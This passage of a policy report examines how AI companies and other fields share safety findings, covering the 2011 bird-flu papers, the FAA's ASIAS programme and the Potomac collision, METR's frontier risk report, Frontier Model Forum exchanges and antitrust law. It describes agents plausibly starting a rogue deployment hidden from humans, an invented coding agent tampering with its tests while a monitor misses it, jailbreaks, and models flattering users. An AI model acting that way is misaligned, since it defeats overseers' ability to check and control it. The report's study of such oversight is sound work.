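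METR contradicted Anthropic's August report, which is some evidence that it wasn't simply protecting its access. This evidence isn't decisive, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and some investors would welcome news of rapid progress. A second reviewer with the same access would help more. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants the US Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

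### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Influenza researchers faced a harder version of the problem in 2011 because the people who needed the dangerous details were scattered around the world. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health had helped fund both projects. Fouchier submitted a paper to Science, and Kawaoka one to Nature.

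The US government asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises on research others could misuse. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and any details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The recommendation was not binding. The journals held the papers back while the government looked for a way to give the full text to scientists with a legitimate need for it.

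Laboratories that monitored bird flu in Asia and the Middle East needed to know which changes in the virus should alarm them, and vaccine researchers needed the details too. But somebody had to decide which laboratories qualified, in countries with very different security and sometimes poor relations with the United States, and to stop the recipients from passing the text on. Restricting the text to a few laboratories would have excluded people who might spot the next pandemic, but it would have been unlikely to stay secret if many received it.

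Export law made partial publication even harder. US export controls exempt basic research that scientists intend to publish, so any part withheld from a paper could become subject to those controls. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending the revised paper to Science. Fouchier had also already disclosed the gist of the work at a conference in Malta in September 2011.

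In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, most of them flu specialists, to discuss the papers. They concluded that nobody could set up a system of restricted access quickly enough, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the advisory board considered revised versions and supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

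The board said that the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse, and that it had heard new evidence that the details could improve surveillance. Fouchier's revision also made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died. The board was therefore judging different texts with more information, so its reversal doesn't show that its original advice was wrong. But nobody had managed to arrange restricted access, which also left the board to choose between publishing everything and suppressing most of the methods. Michael Osterholm, a member who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that the organisers had set up the meeting to favour the outcome it reached.

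Restricted release might be easier for AI developers than it was in the flu case. If only a handful of companies build models with a particular weakness, few people need the details, and a lawyer can draft the terms before anyone has a sensitive finding to share. A finding about openly released models would be closer to the flu case, because anyone running a copy might need it.

### Cryptographic weaknesses found by AI

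Anthropic has published some cryptographic attacks in full. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an improved attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication helped other cryptographers at little risk.

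On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had independently found weaknesses in cryptographic protocols, but they withheld the details. In a joint statement quoted in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), they said that they had promptly told the US government and were consulting it closely on "what to disclose and when". They saw no immediate threat to the public, but had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop people from using their models to develop new attacks.

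The US National Security Agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their AI cryptography research and continue it only through small teams that coordinated with the agency (HeadTopics, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*). The companies announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

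The public has some independent assurance that the problem is real. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid and agreed that there was no immediate danger. But a hostile government can learn even from a bare announcement that weaknesses exist and that AI can find them. Two companies succeeded independently, which suggests that a third could.

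The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. This gives defenders a strong reason to keep looking for attacks. It doesn't require them to publish an attack before anyone has a defence, but they can't count on it staying secret.

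Keeping an attack secret gives people time to replace the weak protocols, but this helps only if they do so. The maker of a single program can usually fix a fault within weeks, and the finder can then publish. Thousands of organisations may use the same cryptographic protocol, and replacing it everywhere can take years. US security agencies called for rapid upgrades three days before the joint statement, and large technology companies supported the call. Without seeing the attack, organisations can follow such advice but can't tell which of their systems to replace first, and outside cryptographers can't check whether the replacements share the weakness.

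## Trusted intermediaries that see everything and publish less

When a company redacts its own report, readers must trust that it cut only what was necessary. The company can ease that problem by giving the full material to a trusted intermediary, as Anthropic did when METR reviewed its redactions. An intermediary that collects records from a whole industry can also find patterns that no single company could find alone. If ten airlines each have two near-misses at the same airport in a year, each may attribute its own two to bad luck, but an intermediary with all their records would see that there were twenty.

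### Terms to settle before anyone shares

The parties have to decide who pays for the intermediary. Companies that fund it can threaten to stop. If a regulator pays, the companies may suspect that their secrets will reach its enforcement staff. Donors avoid both problems, but they can lose interest and can't make a company co-operate.

Organisations also have to decide what the intermediary may see. If it sees only summaries, it has to rely on whoever wrote them, as METR found with Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. Raw records are harder to slant, but storing every organisation's records in one place would attract theft and legal demands.

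A company may want to approve the release of each confidential fact, which protects its trade secrets. It may instead want to approve the whole report, which would let it suppress a finding. Some members will also want the right to leave without public notice. That makes joining less risky, but the members with the most to hide have the strongest reason to leave, and readers won't know that they ever took part.

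The hardest term to settle is whether a report can lead to punishment. If a pilot loses a licence after admitting a mistake, neither that pilot nor their colleagues will admit the next one. But a regulator that promises never to look at the data can't correct a danger it hasn't heard about.

### How US airlines pool their records

In 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the aviation industry launched a voluntary programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The FAA regulates US airlines and runs air traffic control, so its own mistakes can also cause accidents. Airlines contribute flight-recorder data from ordinary flights as well as those that went wrong. They also contribute reports in which pilots describe safety problems, including their own errors.

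A committee of airline managers, union representatives and FAA staff reviews each of these reports, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. Pilots have good reason to be frank, because nobody can use an accepted report to discipline the pilot who filed it, and federal rules protect it from public disclosure. The committee rejects reports that involve gross negligence, apparent crime, alcohol, drugs or deliberate falsehood.

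The records go to the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the FAA. The FAA chose MITRE, so the intermediary works for the regulator, but ASIAS stresses that MITRE has no commercial interest in the data. Each contributor still owns what it submits, and no other member can open it directly. The programme's rules forbid using the information to punish anyone.

*FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), the first of two audits by the Transportation Department's inspector general, describes the process in full. At that time, airlines removed crew and company names from their records before sending them. MITRE then combined the records with other data, such as radar tracks and weather. A board drawn from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions controlled every use of the data and approved each study. An airline could log in and compare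 its figures with the average for similar airlines, but could not look up a named rival's figures.

One study examined unnecessary warnings that aircraft over Northern California were flying too close to the ground. Its findings helped to identify other places in the country with the same problem. Such successes were fairly rare at first. A joint industry and government team had identified 76 safety improvements since 2007, and the auditors credited confidential ASIAS data with only five. But the programme had spent much of those six years recruiting airlines and getting their records into a common format.

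### Near-complete membership and limited use

ASIAS had 11 airlines when MITRE took over in 2007 and 44 by 2013, when it captured confidential data from 95% of US airline operations. The second audit, DOT Office of Inspector General (2021), counted 41 airlines in September 2020, which the FAA said accounted for 99% of operations. That is a remarkable share for a voluntary programme, given that the US defence department can't say what share of its compulsory reports it receives.

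But these percentages describe only the airlines that took part, and many of them supplied only some of their records. In 2013 ASIAS had flight-recorder data for only about 41% of airline operations. Some airlines had no programme for collecting it, and some older aircraft lacked the equipment. One airline captured only 60–75% of its data each month because it had too few mechanics to download the rest. ASIAS had no recorder data for some types of aircraft that made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year.

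The FAA's inspectors, who check that airlines operate safely, saw very little of the pooled data. In 2013 the agency had about 70 accounts with access to the confidential part, mostly for members of the programme's committees. The auditors surveyed inspectors and analysts, and 216 of the 292 who knew something about ASIAS (74%) said that national trends would improve their oversight. This is weak evidence that the trends would have prevented accidents, because people seldom turn down more information. The FAA had nevertheless promised to give inspectors the trends by December 2010, then moved the date to December 2015. In 2021 the auditors found that inspectors still had no access.

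FAA officials argued that airlines and pilots had never supplied these data for surveillance. That is a good reason to keep individual records from inspectors, but a poor reason to withhold trends. An inspector who learns that crews of one aircraft type keep landing too fast can check for the problem at an airline without knowing who reported it. The auditors recommended sharing combined, de-identified trends with inspectors.

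They also cited the 2009 crash of a Colgan Air flight. The airline had no working programme for analysing flight recorder data, and the NTSB thought the airline might have benefited from what others knew about the same type of aircraft.

The 2021 audit also found that the FAA had no robust process for deciding which requests for analysis to handle first. An intermediary with data from 99% of operations can't examine every possible danger, so its usefulness depends on someone asking the right question. The FAA agreed to improve both how it set priorities and the information it gave inspectors.

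### Warnings before the Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The jet was approaching a runway close to a published helicopter route. A helicopter flying over the river's eastern shore at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have been only about 75 feet below an airliner on that approach.

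Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. CBS News' *Near-daily warning signs about helicopters preceded D.C. midair collision, FAA data shows* (2025) counted 99 occasions in 2024 when a helicopter on the same routes came within 500 feet of an aircraft landing or taking off.

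The figure of 15,214 exaggerates the danger because it comes from radar, which can't show whether a helicopter pilot could see the airliner and had agreed to stay clear of it, a routine practice at this airport. But NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the air traffic system's over-reliance on this practice among the causes of the collision, along with the position of the route and the FAA's failure to act on earlier recommendations. It names the absence of effective data sharing as a contributing factor.

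Some of the warnings were public. NASA runs a separate reporting system, which removes names and then publishes the reports. In an April 2024 report, an airline pilot described flying about 300 feet above a helicopter with no warning from controllers, and asked for better separation along the river.

After a near-collision in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or closing that section of the helicopter route. The FAA did neither, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation from senior managers. The group also suggested marking danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used the term "hotspots" only for places on the ground.

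### What ASIAS missed

ASIAS was one of several bodies that failed to identify the danger, and unlike the FAA it had no power to move the route. Before the collision, ASIAS and the FAA's air traffic organisation both monitored national indicators of collision risk. A senior FAA official testified that these analyses had not shown the airport to be unusual. The analyses combined all of an airport's traffic, so they could not isolate a problem with helicopters.

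Data from the airliners' collision alarms made the airport look safer than average. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Near Washington it gave 13.9 such instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the system suppresses these instructions below 900 feet on descent to limit false alarms, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. ASIAS had noticed some risk near bridges farther from the runway, but these data could not show it closer in. The system also gives a milder warning that works at lower heights, but about half of the airliners using the airport weren't set up to record it. The low rate of alarms was therefore poor evidence that nothing was wrong.

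ASIAS did have access to radar data that showed encounters at low altitude. Nobody there was actively monitoring them, according to NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026). ASIAS itself supplied the count of 15,214 in the days and weeks after the crash, so its analysts could presumably have noticed the pattern years earlier. This is the strongest criticism of ASIAS's own work. It resembles the auditors' complaint about priorities, though that doesn't mean a request about Washington's helicopters was waiting in a queue.

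The FAA's air traffic organisation also had the radar data, so secrecy doesn't explain why the FAA missed the danger. The organisation's software flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and its reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. In testimony quoted in Insurance Journal's *FAA Admits Faulure to Act on Warnings Before Jet-Copter Collision* (2026), the head of the FAA conceded that "the issue was not a lack of data" but a failure to act on it.

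Wider membership might not have helped much either. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, belonged to ASIAS and reviewed its data every month, but found no heightened risk from helicopters. The data reached PSA three to six months late and did not include the radar-based measures of how close aircraft had come to each other.

The Army did not belong to ASIAS, which was a serious gap because military aircraft made 79% of the helicopter flights on the routes near the airport in the 13 months to January 2025. The Army would have had little to contribute, because it did not collect and pool safety data from its helicopters, and its near-miss records contained nothing from the area. But as a member it could still have received other members' warnings.

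ASIAS covered 99% of airline operations, but an airliner can also collide with an aircraft that doesn't belong to an airline. The auditors had pointed this out in 2013, citing New York, where airliners share the sky with business jets and Manhattan's helicopters. Only a handful of operators other than airlines were contributing data then. By 2024 ASIAS had more than 250 participants, including 15 helicopter organisations.

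### Access after the crash and a public database

Confidentiality restricted the investigation. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB can ask ASIAS only for information related to specific US airline accidents. The programme's board must approve each request and anything the NTSB publishes from the answer. In this case the investigators received only summaries of the pilots' confidential reports. The FAA, whose decisions the NTSB was investigating, has representatives on the board. Even if the board never uses its powers to protect a member, an accident investigator should not have to depend on its permission.

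The investigators had separate trouble with the FAA. Homendy told a Senate hearing that they had been refused access to some reports and that many people were afraid to talk to them, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* (2026).

An operator whose aircraft are causing a problem also can't learn this from averages. If a helicopter has no alarm of its own, its pilot may never find out that it set off an airliner's. Most helicopter operators near Washington didn't know how often helicopters set off these alarms. One changed its procedures after learning that its own aircraft had done so.

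The NTSB concluded that limited access to and use of data on close encounters had made it harder for industry and government to identify the danger. In its letter of 17 February, NTSB (2026) recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and set up a public database of these encounters and their locations (recommendation A-26-37). It also recommended that the FAA notify the parties involved in such events while the relevant data still exist (A-26-38).

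A public database would not have to break the confidentiality promises behind ASIAS, because radar can show that two aircraft came close without a pilot admitting to a mistake or an airline handing over its recorder data. Analysts could still use the confidential reports, without publishing them, to work out why the encounters happened. A shared definition of a close encounter matters as much as public access, because without one nobody can tell whether one airport is more dangerous than another. Price (2026) noted in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones.

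In February 2026, Homendy said the FAA was starting to evaluate its data but had not developed a simple definition of a close call. The Transportation Department said the FAA would diligently consider the new recommendations.

### METR's assessment of four AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (May 2026) is probably the closest thing in AI to ASIAS. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", its term for a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It assessed each company as a whole instead of waiting for a particular model's release, so that it could repeat the assessment periodically.

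Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning a model writes before it answers. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a single public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, as notice rather than for approval, and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

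| Term | ASIAS | METR's 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who supports the intermediary | The FAA, for which MITRE runs a research centre | Donors, with free use of the companies' models |
| What it sees | Recorder data and pilots' reports, plus radar and other records | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public information from the companies |
| Who approves publication | A board of government, industry and union representatives | Each company approves its own non-public facts, and METR decides the rest |
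| Whether members can leave unnoticed | They can leave, and the 2013 audit's chart of membership omitted those that had | Yes, until they approve non-public facts for release |
| Protection from punishment | Programme rules, and federal rules for accepted pilot reports | Agreements with METR, which has no power to punish |

*How the two intermediaries settled the same terms.*

The biggest improvement on METR's earlier work was that companies could not veto the public report, whereas Anthropic had kept a veto over METR's separate review that same month. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to shut it down. The companies are unlikely to have chosen to publicise that conclusion, which suggests that METR's editorial independence was real. METR added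 in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the breadth of its analysis and depth of its access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

The companies could still remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. Anthropic's sabotage reports showed where each cut was made, but readers of the joint report have only METR's general assurance that it disclosed any redaction important to its conclusions.

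Legal protection is weaker too. The FAA can promise not to punish a pilot over an accepted report, because the FAA imposes the penalties. METR can only promise not to pass on a company's information, and a private agreement doesn't normally protect documents from a court order.

### Leaving without public notice

A company could withdraw from METR's pilot for any reason, without public notice, until it approved non-public information for release. It could therefore read METR's private report on its own operations before deciding whether to stay.

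Suppose six developers join an assessment and METR finds weak monitoring at two of them. If one of those two leaves, readers see one company with weak monitoring among five, and if both leave, they see none among four. METR could report truthfully on every remaining company and still give a misleading picture of the industry.

The option may have been worth offering in a first attempt, because the process had no established template and a company that would have refused a binding commitment might agree to try something it could abandon. But METR could remove most of the bias by naming the participants at the start, as trial registers do, or at least by publishing how many there were.

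METR's website now also names Amazon, which is not in the May report, among the companies piloting its risk assessments. Amazon may have joined for the second round, which METR planned for late 2026, and there is no reason to assume that it dropped out of the first. A list of the original participants would show whether it took part in the first round.

### How relationships shaped the report

METR was unusually open about the compromises it made to keep good relationships with the companies. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

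Leaving out a claim that METR couldn't defend is ordinary good practice. Avoiding comparisons is harder to justify, because a customer or regulator might reasonably want to know which company monitors its agents least well. ASIAS also hides airlines' identities, but the FAA inspects each airline regardless of what ASIAS publishes. Few readers of METR's report have another way to check what happens inside the four companies.

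A reader of the report commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This seems broadly right. METR wouldn't lose a fee if a company withdrew, but it could lose access to that company's models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. MITRE is in a stronger position. If one airline left ASIAS, MITRE would still have data from 40 others and the radar data, whereas METR would lose a quarter of its participants if one company left.

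METR wrote that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability" and called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to an assessor and to the public. METR's openness about the compromises helps readers decide how far to trust the report, but they still can't know what a less accommodating assessor would have published.

### What employees may tell an assessor

An outside assessor also relies on employees to explain what a company's documents leave out. A researcher's job may include talking to the assessor, but company policy may limit what the researcher can disclose and through which channel. If their employer doesn't give clear instructions, cautious employees may say less than the policy allows.

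Aviation has a more settled procedure. Pilots know where to send a report, and a committee that includes their union decides whether to accept it. An AI company could write rules for which employees may speak to an assessor and about what, and let someone outside management judge alleged breaches of those rules.

But written protections don't always work. The FAA had a confidential reporting system for controllers too, yet a former employee of the Washington airport's control tower said managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad". She said she faced retaliation after repeatedly raising safety concerns, and she eventually took another job within the FAA.

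## Agreements to exchange findings between rival firms

When METR publishes what it learned inside four companies, rival developers read the same edited version as everyone else. A company that discovers a new way around its own safeguards could help its rivals much faster by giving their engineers the details directly. But it has reason to hesitate, because the rivals may use the information to improve their products and because US courts treat private exchanges between competitors with suspicion. An exchange agreement has to limit both risks while still sharing enough for the engineers to learn something.

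### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main agreement of this kind in AI is between the members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and all six members signed the agreement in March 2025. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. During that time it had also arranged a few briefings, for example on jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards) that Anthropic was publishing.

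The companies had already promised the White House in 2023 that they would share information about risks with each other and with governments. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that nobody set up a way to monitor those promises. They scored 16 companies on public evidence up to the end of 2024, and the six Forum members ranked highest. But one of the 30 criteria was whether a company had a forum for sharing information, so membership itself may have raised their scores.

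The 2025 agreement covers information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data. Information about threats covers attempts to break into or manipulate a model and who might be behind them. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

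Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for certain purposes. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), published by the Forum, lists nine: detecting threats, developing models safely, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, strengthening safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and finding weaknesses in the company's own systems.

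Members may use shared information for safety research, but safety research is not one of the categories of information to share. A member can therefore study a rival's jailbreak and keep the resulting research to itself.

The Frontier Model Forum calls the first year of its members' information-sharing agreement promising. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that either a researcher or an attacker might ask. By May, the Forum was crediting the exchange with concrete safety improvements at member companies.

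Outsiders can't check any of this. The text of the agreement is not public, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three publications about the exchange, none of which gives a figure for how much members have shared or an example of a safeguard that changed because of a rival's warning. The public account would be the same if five members were free-riding on the sixth. The Forum has a fair reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but it could publish the number of items in each category and the number of contributing members without helping an attacker.

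### What happens to one finding

The invented company from earlier sections had a small monitoring model that failed to catch a coding agent tampering with the tests that check its work. Suppose the company belongs to the Forum and wants to share the whole project.

| Part of the finding | Does it fit a category? |
|---|---|
| The monitor misses changes to time limits | Probably a vulnerability, if companies use similar monitors, because someone could exploit the gap |
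| The agent tampers with tests without anyone asking it to | Perhaps a capability of concern, under model autonomy, if the behaviour could lead to large-scale harm |
| Training a small model on labelled examples does not catch unfamiliar tampering | Doubtful, because the company abandoned the monitor before relying on it |
| The team's idea of why the method failed | No obvious category |

*An invented finding, sorted by the Forum's published descriptions.*

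The findings in the first two rows would help another company fix a gap or add a test, while those in the last two would stop it from spending four months on the same idea. So the agreement seems to work best for urgent warnings and worst for negative results that go unpublished. Google DeepMind's disappointing results on sparse autoencoders would fit the agreement's categories even less well, since they concerned a research tool and revealed no flaw in any released model. The members may read the categories more broadly in private, but a lawyer who has to approve each disclosure will probably read them narrowly.

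Even permitted uses of a finding can benefit the recipient commercially. The Forum's list allows members to use findings to close known safety gaps, so a recipient may train its own agent not to tamper with tests, which also makes the agent a better product. An engineer who has learned which kinds of tampering are hardest to catch will also still know this after moving to a product team.

### Sharing to stop copying, and plans for new members

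In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation (carried by the Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*). Distillation means training a new model on the answers of an existing one, which costs far less than building one from scratch. The companies objected to competitors, especially in China, doing this in breach of their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed its participation, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

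This exchange has a safety rationale, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, and the companies also have a lot of money at stake. US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an unnamed person familiar with their findings. It is not publicly known whether the companies treat distillation as a "threat" under the 2025 agreement or share the information under some other arrangement.

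The case suggests that rivals will share readily when an outsider is costing all of them money. Each company wants the others to block the copying too, since an outsider that can't copy Claude may copy ChatGPT instead. A company gets no such benefit from sharing a failed alignment experiment.

In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May it still named the same six companies and said it was working to expand. It was also exploring exchanges with governments, but warned that members would hold back if sharing a finding triggered a duty to report it. Expansion would bring in more developers' findings, but each new member also makes a leak more likely, and current members suspect some of the developers outside the Forum of copying them.

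### How cybersecurity firms share warnings

Cybersecurity has had organisations like the Forum for much longer. An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, collects warnings about attacks from companies in one industry and passes them to the rest. The US government began encouraging industries to set up these centres in 1998, and banks, electricity companies and hospitals now have them. Members usually pay a fee. The centre's analysts can remove a company's name from a report, compare the report with others and send out a warning.

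A bank that reports an attack through a centre with thousands of members can reasonably expect to stay anonymous, but a company in the six-member Forum can't count on anonymity.

Many centres mark their warnings with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how widely recipients may share the information. The hypothetical finding might need all of these labels.

| Label | Who may receive the information | Possible use for the tampering finding |
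|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who were given it | An attack through the time-limit gap that is happening now |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | How to reproduce the gap |
| Amber | The same people, plus clients who need to know | Settings that customers should change |
| Green | The wider professional community, but not the public | Small monitors may miss unfamiliar tampering |
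| Clear | Anyone | Test monitors on kinds of tampering that they have not seen |

*The labels of the Traffic Light Protocol, with invented examples.*

An AI exchange needs both the labels, which limit who receives information, and the Forum's covered uses, which limit what recipients do with it. A strict label is not always the safest choice. If the company marks the time-limit gap Red, for example, the person who hears about it can't tell the engineers who would have to fix it. The protocol also has no penalties of its own, so a company that wants compensation for a leak needs a contract as well.

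There is little evidence on how much ISAC members contribute. Better figures exist for Automated Indicator Sharing, a related government programme through which US agencies and companies exchange technical signs of an attack, such as the internet address it came from. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of these indicators had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Officials attributed the fall to the departure of a single federal agency, so most participants had evidently been contributing little. Volume is a crude measure, since one good indicator can be more useful than many outdated ones, but membership is clearly a poor guide to how much an organisation shares.

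The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI centre on this model, led by the Department of Homeland Security. The department's progress is unclear. More than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked better sharing of information and incidents second among AI security priorities for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The paper describes dedicated, trusted systems for this sharing as something still to be built. Because the paper is about security, a centre that followed its advice might circulate warnings about stolen models and hijacked agents but miss most alignment research.

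Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a different body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that it is modelled on FINRA, through which US stockbrokers regulate themselves. However, a federal agency supervises FINRA. A standards body could make sharing test results a condition of membership, but it would also let three large companies influence the rules for everyone else.

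### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Two companies can also learn from each other without a forum. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company gave the other access through its ordinary API and relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model because they would have blocked the tests.

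Anthropic found that o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or agree too easily. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

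These findings were useful partly because a company testing its own models tends to look for failures it already knows about. Both companies also published their results, so anyone could compare them. But the results are a poor guide to which company's models were safer, because each company chose its own tests and had more experience running them on its own models. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 before the reports came out, so they covered OpenAI models that were already being replaced.

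In the exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic did not let each other test unreleased models, and neither had to explain how it trained the models that did badly. Anthropic could discover that GPT-4.1 helped with a harmful request but would have to guess why. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may have kept the exercise to public models. Ordinary commercial secrecy would explain this just as well. Both companies have since let METR, which does not sell a competing chatbot, examine unreleased models.

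Wired reported at the start of August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking Anthropic's terms of service, but had promised to keep access open for safety tests. So two fierce competitors could test each other's models even during a dispute, but the arrangement depended on goodwill, and either side could have ended it.

### Which exchanges break competition law

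Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit production without asking whether the companies had a good reason. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, examining the facts to decide whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

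Exchanging information can also be unlawful by itself if it helps competitors to coordinate. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* names future prices, product strategies and customer data as the riskiest subjects. In the tampering example, one engineer can probably tell another that small monitors miss changes to time limits. It would be much riskier to add that the agent will go on sale in June at half the current price. Sharing an unreleased model carries a risk somewhere between the two, because a rival that tests it for safety also learns how capable it is and can guess when it will be released.

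Companies can face more legal risk from agreeing on how to respond to a finding than from sharing it. Alaga and Schuett proposed that any developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause work and tell the other developers, who would pause similar work. A court may treat a contract to pause together as a limit on output, but if each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to condemn. Sending the warning through an independent auditor gives the companies a better argument, though a court could still reject it.

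Using an intermediary does not by itself make an exchange lawful. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court revived a case in 2026 about competitors that used the same pricing software. The plaintiffs stressed that the software used non-public data and gave common price recommendations. Prices are far more sensitive than jailbreaks, so the parallel is loose, but the case is a good reason to control what the intermediary receives.

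Under the rule of reason, courts weigh benefits to competition, so an agreement is hard to defend on grounds of safety alone. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers justify its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. One of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites that case to argue that agencies may not be allowed to weigh safety against lost competition at all. Sharing a jailbreak should survive this objection, because it improves each company's product and leaves the companies free to compete. A joint slowdown would be much harder to defend, because its purpose is to restrain competition.

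### What the agencies withdrew and what still protects sharing

From 2000 until 2024, companies could consult guidelines from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on working with competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" for arrangements that the agencies would normally leave alone. One covered companies with no more than 20% of a market between them. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could substitute for it. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, arguing that the guidelines were out of date and risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the statutes. According to JD Supra, the FTC voted three to two along party lines, and the agencies had already withdrawn older safe harbours for information exchanges in 2023.

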